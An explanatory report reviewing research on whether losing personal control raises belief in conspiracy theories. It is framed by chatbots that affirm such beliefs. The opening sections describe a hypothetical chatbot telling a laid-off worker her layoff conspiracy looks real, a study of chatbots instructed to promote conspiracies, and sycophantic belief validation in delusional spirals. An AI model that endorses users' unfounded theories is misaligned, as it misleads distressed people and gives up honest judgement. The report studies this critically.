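# Loss of personal control and belief in conspiracy theories affirmed by AI chatbots

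## What the question asks

Psychologists have long proposed that people who feel they have lost control of their lives turn to conspiracy theories, because a hidden plot makes events look ordered and intended. Such people can now also talk at any hour to an AI chatbot, which tends to agree with its user. Suppose a woman loses her job when her employer closes the warehouse where she works. She asks a chatbot whether the owners and city officials secretly planned the layoffs years ago to clear the land. Her only evidence is that a developer has bought the lot next door. The chatbot replies that she has spotted a real pattern and that the closure does look planned, and she ends the conversation more convinced than when she started.

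It is tempting to read this as one story, in which the layoff made her vulnerable and the chatbot did the rest. But the story rests on four separate claims:

1. A threat, such as losing a job, lowers a person's sense of control.
2. A lowered sense of control raises belief in conspiracy theories.
3. A chatbot's agreement raises belief in a conspiracy theory.
4. A chatbot's agreement raises belief more in people with a low sense of control than in other people.

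Each can be true while the others are false. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, give an example of how the links come apart. In their first experiment some participants wrote about an event over which they had no control, and others wrote about last night's dinner. The writing task worked, in that the first group reported less control over their lives. Their belief in conspiracies did not rise, and if anything it was slightly lower. Yet across all the participants, people who reported less control did believe more, with a correlation of about −0.24. (A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.)

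Such a correlation has several possible explanations. Poverty might both reduce people's control and make them more suspicious. Believing a conspiracy theory might also make people feel less in control, since, as Stojanov and her co-authors point out, a theory that treats familiar institutions as illusions seems likely to unsettle a person.

The evidence on chatbots is likewise separate from the evidence on loss of control. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss with a chatbot a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when they instructed it to argue against it. The study did not require participants to have lost control of anything. It also differs somewhat from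 the invented warehouse case, because the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, while the one in the warehouse case merely went along with its user.

The claim about amplification (number 4 above) is the easiest to assume without evidence. It could hold even if lost control never produces a conspiracy belief by itself, because a person under threat might invent no plots but still be readier than usual to accept one that a knowledgeable-sounding source endorses. Alternatively, lost control and chatbot agreement might both raise belief, with their effects adding together but neither amplifying the other. If agreement affects everyone equally, an average from ordinary survey participants is a fair guide to the risk for a woman who has just lost her job, but the average understates her risk if agreement affects her more.

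### Perceived control and the states that resemble it

Perceived personal control is a person's perception that they have the ability, resources or opportunities to get good outcomes or avoid bad ones through their own actions. This definition comes from *Perceived Control*, Thompson and Schlehofer's guide for the US National Cancer Institute. Conspiracy researchers use much the same idea. Whitson et al. (2018), for example, borrow Thompson's earlier definition of a perceived "ability to act on the environment to obtain desired goals". The term refers to how much control people think they have, which may be more or less than they actually have. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. On the Mastery Scale, which Stojanov and colleagues used, people rate how much they agree with seven statements such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me".

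Several other states tend to accompany low control, and studies do not always distinguish them. *COVID-19 related conspiracy beliefs and their relationship with defense strategies* defines *powerlessness* as the perception that one cannot influence relevant issues. It often concerns public matters, such as a pandemic too large for one person's behaviour to affect. *Uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge, *anxiety* is a form of distress, and *distrust* is an expectation that other people or institutions will act badly.

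The warehouse worker could have any one of these without the others. She is uncertain if she doesn't know why the site closed, and anxious if she lies awake worrying about the rent. She feels powerless if she thinks people like her can't influence what companies do. Her perceived control is low only if she thinks her own efforts will make no difference to what happens to her. A colleague with two job offers might distrust the owners completely and still feel in control of his life.

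These distinctions affect what a result can show. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) pooled 279 studies of the motives behind conspiracy belief. It classed uncertainty as an "epistemic" motive, which concerns knowledge, and anxiety and low control as "existential" motives, which concern security. Within the existential group, anxiety and low personal control counted as internal threats, and a feeling of low control over politics and society counted as an external one. Existential motives correlated with conspiracy belief at 0.16, between the paper's benchmarks for small (0.10) and medium (0.20) correlations. That figure averages over anxiety, control and perceived danger, so it doesn't isolate the link between control and conspiracy belief. Experiments have the same problem, because a task that makes people relive a helpless moment probably makes them anxious too.

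### Conspiracy theories, beliefs and mentality

In this report, a conspiracy theory is an explanation of events as the secret plot of powerful people. Scholars disagree about the details, but *How conspiracy theories are defined* (Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo, 2026) found a common core in the 107 academic definitions it collected: 84% mention intention, 75% a group acting together and 72% secrecy. Only 36% require the plotters to be malevolent. About nine in ten include no judgement of the quality of the theory's evidence or reasoning, so its truth has to be settled case by case.

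Some conspiracies are real. In the Watergate affair, members of President Nixon's staff secretly covered up their side's part in a burglary of their opponents' offices. Companies plan layoffs privately, and city officials sometimes take bribes. A chatbot that treated every suspicion of powerful people as a symptom would therefore sometimes be wrong. Still, most theories people bring to researchers are poor. When Costello and colleagues ran an automated fact-check on the claims their participants had chosen, it classified 91% as false and 2% as true.

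*Conspiracy belief* means accepting a particular theory, for instance that the owners and the city plotted to close this warehouse. *Conspiracy mentality* is a general readiness to explain events by conspiracies. Questionnaires for belief name specific plots, while those for mentality use broad statements, such as "Those at the top do whatever they want", which Biddlestone and colleagues quote. The two are strongly correlated, since someone who accepts one theory is more likely to accept others, but the same cause can affect them differently. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which experiments that lowered people's sense of control slightly raised belief in specific theories but had no effect on general measures. A fair summary of this research may therefore report either a small effect or none, depending on which measure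 it refers to.

Suspicion of ordinary corruption also complicates the question. Stojanov and colleagues criticise a well-known experiment that asked people whether Amsterdam city councillors had taken money from construction companies over a new metro line. That would literally be a conspiracy, but it is also a plausible crime, and someone can suspect it without believing that a hidden group runs the world.

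### Conspiracy beliefs and delusions

Much of the research on chatbots and false beliefs concerns delusions, and its results do not automatically apply to conspiracy theories. In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. Other people from the same culture usually do not share it, and it often concerns the believer directly, as in "my neighbours are watching me" or "my wife is an impostor". Conspiracy theories circulate among many people and concern powerful groups and the public.

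Survey data support separating paranoia from conspiracy mentality. Martinez, Shevlin and colleagues (2022), in *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust*, surveyed about 5,000 adults in the United Kingdom, Spain and Ireland. Paranoia here meant a milder, everyday suspicion that other people intend to harm you. In all three countries, a statistical model that treated paranoia and conspiracy mentality as two traits fitted the answers far better than a model that treated them as one. Conspiracy mentality was more closely associated with mistrust of political institutions, while paranoia was more closely associated with judging unfamiliar faces untrustworthy.

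The boundary between conspiracy beliefs and delusions is not sharp, however. Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, argue that philosophers and psychologists have exaggerated it. Like people with delusions, conspiracy believers resist counterevidence and dismiss most of what people outside their own circle tell them. Delusions also borrow from the surrounding culture. Clinicians tend to disregard what a belief is about. When two people believe the same story about 5G masts, *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* distinguishes them by how intense the conviction is, how much of the person's mental life it takes up and whether it stops them functioning.

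*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reserves the term *AI-associated delusions* for persistent false beliefs that a user and a chatbot build up together over sustained use. Researchers have studied such "delusional spirals" in the chat logs of real users, but the paper concludes that no reported case has established that the chatbot caused the delusion. Even a proven case would apply only partly to conspiracy theories. A person who thinks the neighbours are spying on her may find that only the chatbot agrees, whereas the warehouse worker can probably find a dozen former colleagues who share her theory. The chatbot's agreement might matter less to her for that reason, or it might matter more because the chatbot seems neutral.

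### Sycophancy and the two kinds of validation

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Augustin and colleagues note that writers on delusions use the word for several things, including endorsing a belief, elaborating on it and mirroring an emotion. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a stricter test with three conditions: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image; the chatbot's reply moves towards it; and in doing so the chatbot gives up independent judgement or needed correction. On this test, a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence. If the chatbot tells the warehouse worker that her theory fits the facts, but leaves out that falling orders would fit them equally well, the exchange meets all three conditions.

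The test allows ordinary empathy. *Emotional validation* means acknowledging what a user feels without endorsing the claim behind it, as when a chatbot replies that losing a job without warning is frightening and that anyone would want to know who made the decision. *Belief validation* means telling the user that the claim is right. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two language models score nearly 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. They found almost no correlation (0.04) between how much a reply soothed the writer and how much it endorsed the writer's account of causes and blame, which suggests that a chatbot can comfort people without agreeing with them about the facts.

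The distinction is harder to keep in practice for two reasons. First, emotional responses can go wrong by themselves. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes "affective sycophancy", in which a system escalates the user's indignation or affirms their despair. In the Reddit data, replies that intensified emotion clustered with endorsement rather than with comfort. Second, people are not good at noticing endorsement. Untrained raters in the study by Chi and colleagues caught only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had identified. *Position* (2026) reports that relatives who read the transcripts of delusional spirals saw users come to treat ordinary supportive language as evidence. A frightened user may therefore take a reply as confirmation when the system's designers meant it as comfort.

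### Three statistical ideas

An *effect size* measures how large a difference is, not whether chance could have produced it. The most common one, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are ten times as probable if there is no effect as they are under the rival hypothesis. A non-significant result does not provide this comparison, because it may mean either that there is no effect or that the study had too few participants to detect one.

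An *interaction* exists when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, as in these invented scores for belief in a conspiracy theory on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Sense of control | Chatbot stays neutral | Chatbot agrees | Rise due to agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Low | 40 | 55 | 15 |

The interaction is the 10-point difference between the two rises. If the bottom row had risen from 40 to only 45, low control and chatbot agreement would each have been associated with higher belief, but neither would have strengthened the other's link to belief.

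## The theory of compensatory control and its first experiments

Psychologists usually explain the link between lost control and conspiracy belief with compensatory control theory. Aaron Kay and his colleagues proposed it in 2008 to explain why so many people believe in God and defend the political system they live under. Other researchers soon extended the idea to enemies and conspiracies. These fit the theory less easily because, unlike a god or a government, they are not supposed to be on the believer's side.

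### Order as a substitute for control

The theory assumes that people need to see the world as orderly, with events that have causes and outcomes that are not random. Personal control normally helps to meet this need. While the warehouse worker believes that good work keeps her employed, part of her life seems predictable because it depends on what she does. A layoff unrelated to the quality of her work takes away that influence and also suggests that things happen to people at random.

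Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Who needs control?*, describe three stages that follow a loss of personal control. First, the loss threatens the person's belief that the world is orderly. Second, the person compensates by strengthening that belief in another way, for instance by trusting more in a powerful God. Third, the restored sense of order helps the person feel in control again and pursue their goals.

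The second stage works only if order from outside can replace order that people create themselves. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* describes an analogy from Kay's group, in which a full glass represents enough perceived order. Personal control and external control both fill the glass, so a person who loses some of one can make up the loss with the other. The theory is more specific than the idea that frightened people look for comfort, because it predicts that only beliefs that supply order will help and that the substitution will work in both directions.

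Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008), in *God and the government*, tested both predictions. In their first experiment, participants recalled an event that either undermined or affirmed their sense of control, and then rated their belief in God. Those who had recalled a lack of control believed more strongly in a God who controls events. The difference disappeared when the questions presented God as a creator instead, which suggests that the effect depended on God's control over events rather than on religious comfort in general. However, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, report that the experiment had only nine participants per group, and their much larger replication did not find the effect.

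The other four studies tested the rest of the theory. People with reduced control were more likely to deny that chance governed their lives, the defensive reaction the theory predicts. They also defended their social and political system more. Across 67 countries, lower personal control was associated with more support for government control. The last study reversed the procedure. When researchers cast doubt on the usefulness of external systems, participants overestimated their own control. *God or country* (2010) reported a similar trade-off between the two external sources of control, with faith in God rising when faith in the government fell, and vice versa.

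The theory also says that people compensate because randomness is unpleasant. In *On the belief in God* (2008), 47 people did an anxiety-provoking visualisation, which for half of them included a threat to personal control. Anxiety was associated with stronger belief in a controlling God only in the threatened half. But Patheos' *Out of control* (2009) pointed out that the most striking group was the people who stayed calm despite the threat, whose belief was very low. So the pattern might reflect the temperament of calm people as much as the effect of anxiety.

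### From gods to enemies

In *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010), Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild proposed that people exaggerate the power of their enemies to compensate for a lack of control. In their first study, people who habitually felt little control attributed more influence to an enemy after a reminder of hazards in the outside world. In the second, a threat to people's control over such hazards strengthened their belief in the conspiratorial power of a political enemy. In the third, people were especially likely to attribute events to an enemy when society seemed disordered. This fits the theory, since a working government would already supply some order.

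Landau, Kay and Whitson reviewed such experiments in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (2015) and listed four ways people restore a sense of control. The warehouse worker could remind herself that she is good at her job (bolstering her own agency) or trust her union to look after her (relying on an external system). She could decide that anyone who sends out fifty applications gets an interview, which the researchers call *specific structure* because it makes the problem look more predictable. Or she could come to prefer clear, simple and consistent explanations of anything at all, which they call *nonspecific structure*.

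Conspiracy theories belong mainly under nonspecific structure, the category the review added to the earlier three. Such explanations can be unrelated to what the person lost control over, and they can be unpleasant. Across 55 studies, reduced control predicted seeking this kind of structure with a correlation of 0.25 (a d of about 0.5). Hoogeveen and colleagues cite a reanalysis that corrected for unpublished results and lowered the correlation to 0.19. Both figures average over many outcomes, such as finding patterns and reasoning about causes, so neither is an estimate for conspiracy belief.

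### Six experiments on patterns

Whitson and Galinsky (2008) provided the best-known evidence on conspiracies in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*. They argued that people who cannot control a situation try to gain control through perception, by finding meaningful connections among random or unrelated things. On this view, the same process leads people to see a face in a cloud, trust a lucky shirt and suspect a plot.

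The experiments lowered participants' sense of control in three ways. In the first two, participants chose which of two symbols (a letter T inside a circle, for example) fitted a rule, and a computer marked their answers right or wrong at random. A comparison group received no feedback. In experiments 3, 4 and 6, participants recalled an event in which they had no control. In experiment 5, some read that the stock market was volatile and others read that it was stable.

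The participant numbers in this table are inferred from the article's test statistics, because the article does not report how many people took part. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect.

| Experiment | People | Measure | Low control | Comparison | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29 | Need for structure | 44.9 | 38.2 | 0.045 |
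| 2 | 36 | Images seen in 12 pictures that contained none | 5.16 | 3.47 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 41 | Belief that a superstitious act affected an outcome | 4.92 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 25 | Images seen in 10 pictures of random dots | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 25 | Perceived likelihood of conspiracy | 4.42 | 3.50 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 44 | Negative statements recalled about company B (true number: 4) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
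| 6 | 50 | Images seen in pictures that contained none | 5.44 | 3.47 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 50 | Perceived likelihood of conspiracy | 4.76 | 4.20 | 0.04 |

Some design details make the results more persuasive. In experiment 2, both groups found nearly all the images that were there, so the low-control group was not just bad at the task. In experiment 4, everyone recalled a threatening event, and the groups differed only in whether they had been in control of it. Two raters who did not know the hypothesis judged the two groups' events equally threatening. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that any threat makes people suspicious.

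Experiment 5 used a standard test for false correlations. Participants read 16 positive and 8 negative statements about company A, and 8 positive and 4 negative ones about company B, so the proportions were identical. Those who had read about a volatile market remembered more negative statements about B than they had seen, and 25% of them invested in it, compared with 58% of those who had read about a stable market. These percentages are consistent with 5 of 20 people and 14 of 24. The experiment is weaker evidence about personal control than the others because an unpredictable market mainly creates uncertainty.

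Experiment 6 tested whether people see patterns because lacking control is unpleasant. After recalling an uncontrollable event, some participants answered questions about a value that mattered to them, a procedure called self-affirmation. In an example from Kellogg Insight's *Seeing Is Believing, Unless It Isn't* (2008), someone who valued political influence had to say whether they would rather found an orchestra or a debating society. Other participants answered similar questions about a value they cared little about. Only this second group saw more images and conspiracies than people who had recalled nothing. The self-affirmed participants scored about the same as those people, with 3.24 for images and 4.18 for conspiracies.

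The result suggests that the effect depends on how people feel and is not just careless thinking. It does not show that the feeling is a lack of control, because self-affirmation also relieves several other unpleasant states, including rumination and learned helplessness, as Whitson and Galinsky note. The statistical result also depends on the choice of test. The p-values in the table come from a test that compared the unaffirmed group with the other two combined. A general test for any difference among the three groups gave p-values of 0.09 for images and 0.13 for conspiracies. Whitson and Galinsky defend their choice by saying that they had predicted which group would differ.

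They also acknowledge that the samples were small, but argue that the effects had to be large to reach significance and that the results were all in the same direction. The first argument is weak, because any significant effect in a study this small will look large even if the true effect is small. With 25 people in two roughly equal groups, a difference reaches p = 0.05 only if it exceeds about 0.8 standard deviations.

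The consistency is also less reassuring than it looks, because every p-value in the table lies between 0.02 and 0.09. If the experiments had had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, more than half of the p-values should have been below 0.01. Assuming an effect of average size for psychology, Stojanov and colleagues later estimated this chance at 17% for one of these experiments and 18% for the work by Sullivan's team. However, the effect of lacking control had a p-value of 0.002 in an additional conspiracy experiment with 86 people, which the article describes only in a note.

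A separate problem is that these experiments did not measure belief in any actual conspiracy theory. In one scenario, described in a Goldsmiths thesis (Thresher-Andrews, 2020), participants imagine being an administrator who expects a promotion, notices a flurry of emails between a colleague and the boss, and then does not get the job. They are asked how far the emails and the outcome are connected. Suspecting a connection is not eccentric, and it resembles the everyday paranoia discussed in the previous section more than a theory about world events. However, in the additional experiment, about half the participants read scenarios that happened to someone else, and the effect was just as large for them, so the suspicion did not depend on being the victim.

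### Raising control instead of lowering it

Experiments that compare only people who recall having no control with people who recall having full control cannot show whether the first group became more suspicious or the second less so. Van Prooijen and Acker (2015), in *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories*, added a neutral baseline and reported that affirming control lowered conspiracy belief below that baseline.

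Oaklander (2015) reports in *Here's Why People Believe In Conspiracy Theories* that the experiment's 119 participants wrote about times when they did or did not have control. They then answered questions about a building project in Amsterdam that had damaged the foundations of many houses. The project was the metro line mentioned in the previous section, where the suspected plot amounted to ordinary corruption.

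If the finding holds, helping people feel more in control might make them less suspicious without anyone having to argue about the conspiracy theory. But it is not clear that a writing task can raise people's sense of control. In a study by Stojanov and colleagues, people who wrote about an event they had fully controlled scored no higher on perceived control than people who wrote about last night's dinner (2.89 against 2.96 on a four-point scale). They note that other attempts to raise perceived control above its normal level have also failed. Perhaps most people already feel reasonably in control, in which case affirmation would help only those who have lost that feeling.

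Van Prooijen and Acker also looked for evidence outside the laboratory, using a survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans from the last months of 1999, when many people feared that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. Those who feared this "millennium bug" more were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories, such as that the government was hiding evidence of UFOs. Unlike a writing exercise, the threat was real to respondents. But the survey measured fear, not control, and someone who is easily convinced by alarming claims might well believe in both the bug and the UFO cover-up. The studies of job loss and disasters discussed later provide better tests.

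### Why a hostile plot might comfort anyone

Even if all these experiments had been large and clean, the theory would still have to explain why believing in a powerful, hidden and hostile group would make anyone feel better. Its defenders answer that people take comfort in the structure the belief provides, even though the group's intentions are bad. Gibbs and colleagues write that people would sometimes rather think an antagonist intended an event than that it was random. They cite a finding that people who felt little personal control were more likely to believe in secret agreements among Jews. Skeptophilia's *Order out of chaos* (2015) quotes defenders who cite a similar finding in medicine, where reduced control made people favour structured but pessimistic accounts of how a disease would progress.

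An enemy may also have practical advantages over chance, because an enemy can be identified, studied and perhaps beaten. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* traces this argument to a 1969 book by the anthropologist Ernest Becker. In *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) suggest that believers can also reject the official story and feel that they have an alternative, and that they may feel safer for having spotted the cheats.

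The fourth study by Sullivan and colleagues provides the most direct evidence for this answer. After a threat to control, people who thought about an enemy whose power was ambiguous saw less risk in the outside world and felt more in control themselves. Most of the other experiments did not test this return of personal control, which is the third stage of the theory.

Stojanov and colleagues object that people want some order but not the maximum, and a theory that leaves nothing unexplained may supply too much. They add that religion, science, the government and a belief in progress can also compensate for lost control, and are better sources of order because none of them requires a person to think that evil people run the world or to put up with the stigma of saying so. A conspiracy theory should therefore be a last resort. This second objection is weaker for people who no longer trust institutions.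 The warehouse worker, for example, may not find the city government comforting if she already suspects that it took bribes.

Conspiracy theories may also reduce people's sense of control. Stojanov and her co-authors cite an experiment by Jolley and Douglas in which people who read conspiracy theories about vaccines felt more powerless than people who read material against such theories. In *Can Conspiracy Beliefs Be Beneficial?*, Liekefett, Christ and Becker (2022) followed two groups of 405 and 1,012 people over time. People who were generally more anxious and felt more threatened held stronger conspiracy beliefs, but PsyPost's *Having a conspiratorial mindset doesn't appear to help people deal with uncertainty* reports that holding these beliefs did not appear to reduce anxiety. This counts against the third stage of the theory but does not refute the whole theory, since people may turn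 to conspiracy theories for relief even if they don't get it.

The doubt about the third stage also makes it harder to interpret the negative correlation between sense of control and conspiracy belief. If conspiracy theories restored control, believers should end up feeling about as much in control as everyone else, and the correlation should shrink or vanish. The negative correlation fits just as well with beliefs that fail to compensate or that make people feel worse, though researchers often treat it as support for the theory. Stojanov and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which correlation the theory predicts.

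Sullivan's result and that of the vaccine experiment may both be right if the kind of enemy matters. Thresher-Andrews observes that people can expose or resist an identified group but can do nothing about a vast unseen force. The warehouse worker who suspects her employer and two officials can go to a lawyer or a newspaper, and having a target may well make her feel more capable. If she instead believes that a hidden elite arranges every closure in the country, she has an explanation for her layoff but less reason to think her actions will matter.

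## Failed replications and what they rule out

From 2018 onwards, several teams tested the early experiments' prediction with more participants. Most found that people who had just recalled an uncontrollable event did not believe in conspiracies, see patterns or trust in God any more than other participants. How much this counts against the theory depends partly on whether the tasks lowered people's sense of control, which they did in only some of the experiments.

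### Seven experiments and a reanalysis

In *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, Van Elk and Lodder (2018) reported seven experiments testing whether people who lack control see patterns that are not there. The first three measured magical thinking, the fourth conspiracy beliefs and the fifth paranormal beliefs. The last two measured agent detection, the tendency to sense that some being is present or responsible.

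Researchers also used different methods to lower control, according to an overview by Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* Some participants recalled unpleasant events, some read 64 short descriptions of situations with high or low control, and some worked on unsolvable anagrams. In the conspiracy experiment, people recalled a negative event that they either had or had not controlled, then filled in a questionnaire about conspiracy beliefs.

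Lowering control had no detectable effect on any of the main measures, and the Bayesian analyses also favoured no effect. The variety of methods makes this more convincing, because a null result from a single task could be due to a flaw in that task. But only one of the seven experiments measured conspiracy beliefs, so the evidence on those beliefs comes mainly from later work.

To check for publication bias, Van Elk and Lodder also re-ran the 2015 meta-analysis by Landau, Kay and Whitson, which had linked reduced control to the search for structure. Journals publish significant results more readily than null ones, and a small study reaches significance only if its estimated effect is large. If the null results stay unpublished, the small studies in print will show bigger effects than the large studies. Researchers look for this pattern by plotting each study's effect against its standard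 error, which measures the estimate's imprecision.

The original meta-analysis had found no sign of publication bias. Hoogeveen and colleagues explain that it had overestimated the standard errors, possibly through a coding mistake, which made missing studies harder to detect. With the standard errors corrected, the average correlation was 0.26, and adjusting for publication bias lowered it to the 0.19 mentioned earlier. That is still above zero, but such adjustments depend on guesses about unpublished results.

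The early conspiracy experiments also look doubtful because they were unlikely to detect an effect of average size. Stojanov and colleagues gave the experiment by Van Prooijen and Acker a 22% chance of detecting one, compared with 17% for the work by Whitson and Galinsky and 18% for the work by Sullivan's team. Multiplying these gives less than a 1% chance that all three would succeed. Either the true effect was much larger than average, or luck and selective reporting helped. Two experiments that found no effect, by Hart and Graether and by Nyhan and Zeitzoff, had better chances of detecting an average one (52% and 88%).

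### The controlling God, tested again

The replication by Hoogeveen and colleagues tested the theory's best-known finding, that recalling a lack of control strengthens belief in a God who controls events. It was a registered report, so the researchers and reviewers agreed on the hypotheses and analyses before anyone collected data. Aaron Kay, who led the original study, was a co-author.

The 438 Dutch and 391 American participants recalled something good that had happened to them in the past few months. Half described an event they had total control over, and half described one they had no control over. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far God or some other nonhuman entity controls what happens in the world. American ratings averaged 3.37 after the no-control task and 3.20 after the full-control task. Dutch ratings were lower after the no-control task (2.55) than after the full-control task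 (2.76). Bayes factors favoured "no effect" by 11 to 1 in the United States and by 5 to 1 in the Netherlands.

This failure to replicate is strong evidence against the original finding but weaker evidence against the theory, because the task did not change how much control people felt they had over their lives. The two groups differed on that measure by 0.08 standard deviations in the United States and 0.01 in the Netherlands. Participants in the no-control group reported far less control over the event itself, so they had followed the instructions. But the events were often pleasant and minor. For example, one American described a neighbour quietly paying for everyone's dinner, an event outside the participant's control but not much of a threat.

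Kay's team had argued that such a check might fail even if the task worked, because people who have just affirmed their belief in a controlling God may already feel that order has returned, and so report no lack of control. Hoogeveen and colleagues reply that belief in God did not rise in their study, so nothing had restored the feeling of control, and the questions should have detected any drop the task caused.

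They also looked at people's general sense of control, regardless of which event they had recalled. Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed more in a controlling God. The correlation was only −0.14 (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation), but the Bayes factor in favour of a relation was over 1,000. Among the Dutch, the Bayes factor was 12 to 1 in favour of no relation. The researchers suggest that the Dutch, who are less religious and have a stronger welfare state, may look to the government or to science instead.

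However, they also note that believing God decides everything logically implies that you decide less yourself. The American correlation might therefore partly reflect this implication, and need not mean that people adopted the belief for comfort. The same problem arises with conspiracy theories, because someone who thinks a hidden elite runs the country has a reason to report little control over their own life, whatever led them to that view.

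### Six studies of conspiracy belief

Stojanov and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether losing control increases belief in conspiracy theories. They conducted six online experiments with workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The start of this report describes the first experiment. Most of the later ones ruled out a possible explanation for the earlier null results.

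The table compares people who recalled a lack of control with people who recalled something neutral or nothing. Belief scores run from 1 to 7, except in study 4, where they run from 1 to 9. The last column gives the probability that there is no effect, for a reader who began by thinking both possibilities equally likely. (In study 2 it compares the low-control group with a high-control group.)

| Study | People | New feature | Belief, low control | Belief, neutral | Probability of no effect |
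| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 272 | One uncontrollable event | 3.66 | 3.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 271 | Ten uncontrollable situations | 3.96 | 3.77 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 195 | No questions about control | 3.33 | 3.19 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 192 | Fifteen specific theories | 3.27 | 3.31 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 281 | Theories with and without a controlling group | 2.03 | 2.03 | 0.93 |
| 6a | 259 | Reminder of a competent government | 3.98 | 4.15 | 0.90 |
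| 6b | 242 | Reminder of an incompetent government | 4.16 | 4.08 | 0.93 |

A probability of 0.93 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 13 in favour of "no effect". The figure for study 1 is much less decisive, but only because the low-control group believed less than the neutral group, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

In Study 2, participants listed ten situations in their lives that they could not control, instead of describing one. The researchers thought this task would be stronger, but it worked less well, and participants' sense of control was not reliably lower than that of people who had listed nothing.

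Study 3 left out the manipulation check, which asked people how much control they have over their lives. Answering it might remind them that they have quite a lot, which would undo the task's effect before they reach the conspiracy questions. Without the check, there was still no significant difference.

Study 4 replaced general statements about hidden powers with named theories, such as a New World Order planning to rule the world. Study 5 tested whether only some theories provide the order that people supposedly seek. It used seven pairs of theories that other participants had judged about equally believable. In one pair, the first theory was that Russia started the hippie movement to weaken American values, and the second was that Russia secretly sent people into space before Yuri Gagarin and they died there. Only the first describes someone steering events, so it should appeal more to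 people who have lost control. Recalling a lack of control did not make participants favour either kind of theory.

Study 6 tested whether people turn to conspiracy theories only when the government can't provide order. Participants read about either the well-organised response to Hurricane Irma in 2017 or the failed response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. If the idea were right, the recall task should have raised belief mainly in the Katrina group. The scores differed slightly in that direction, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.26).

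Pooling all the studies except the second, Stojanov and colleagues estimated the effect at d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.13. This rules out effects close to the size of those in the early studies, where a difference had to be around 0.8 to reach significance, but it leaves room for a very small effect, which may be all anyone should have expected.

Each of the six experiments was too small to reliably detect the effect that study 1 would predict. In study 1 the task lowered people's sense of control by about 0.6 standard deviations, and sense of control correlated with belief at −0.24. If that whole correlation exists because low control causes belief, the task should have raised belief by roughly 0.6 × 0.24, or 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and the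 largest of the six had 501 people altogether. The pooled interval only narrowly excludes 0.14, and it is unknown how much the task lowered control in the studies that didn't measure it.

### The experiments taken together

Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, combined 45 effect sizes from 23 published and unpublished experimental studies. The overall effect was not significant (d = −0.05). According to Rigg (2021), in *Study suggests conspiracy theory beliefs are not used to compensate...*, the average sample was 375 people and 78% of the studies used a recall task.

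The meta-analysis also tested whether the effect depended on how researchers had run the experiment. The effect did not depend on whether they compared low control with a neutral condition or with high control, how they threatened control, whether they checked that the threat had worked, or what kind of participants they recruited. But the predicted effect was more likely to appear when researchers asked about specific conspiracy theories than when they asked about general or abstract claims.

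This exception gives the theory only weak support. Studies 4 and 5 above asked about specific theories and found no effect. When researchers test several features at once, one may also stand out by chance. Some "specific" questions concern fairly plausible wrongdoing, like the bribes in the Amsterdam metro study. People who feel powerless might therefore become more suspicious of officials without becoming more likely to believe in secret world governments.

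Nyhan and Zeitzoff's experiment is useful because it took place in the Middle East and North Africa, rather than with the usual American and European samples, and because they registered their main test in advance. In a passage that Gelman (2018) quotes, they report that lowering control had no effect compared with either raising it or leaving it alone. Oddly, their survey data linked more conspiracy belief to feelings of low control and also to feelings of high control. They declined to speculate about the reason. Perhaps some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would also inflate other correlations in this field.

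Some later experiments did find a link between lack of control and conspiracy belief. Whitson et al. found that recalling a loss of control raised conspiracy beliefs among people first led to think about their hopes and ambitions (a "promotion focus"), but not among those led to think about duties and avoiding harm. If that is right, an average over everyone would hide a real effect in some people. In the first study of the Goldsmiths thesis, Thresher-Andrews also found higher conspiracy belief among participants who felt a lack of control.

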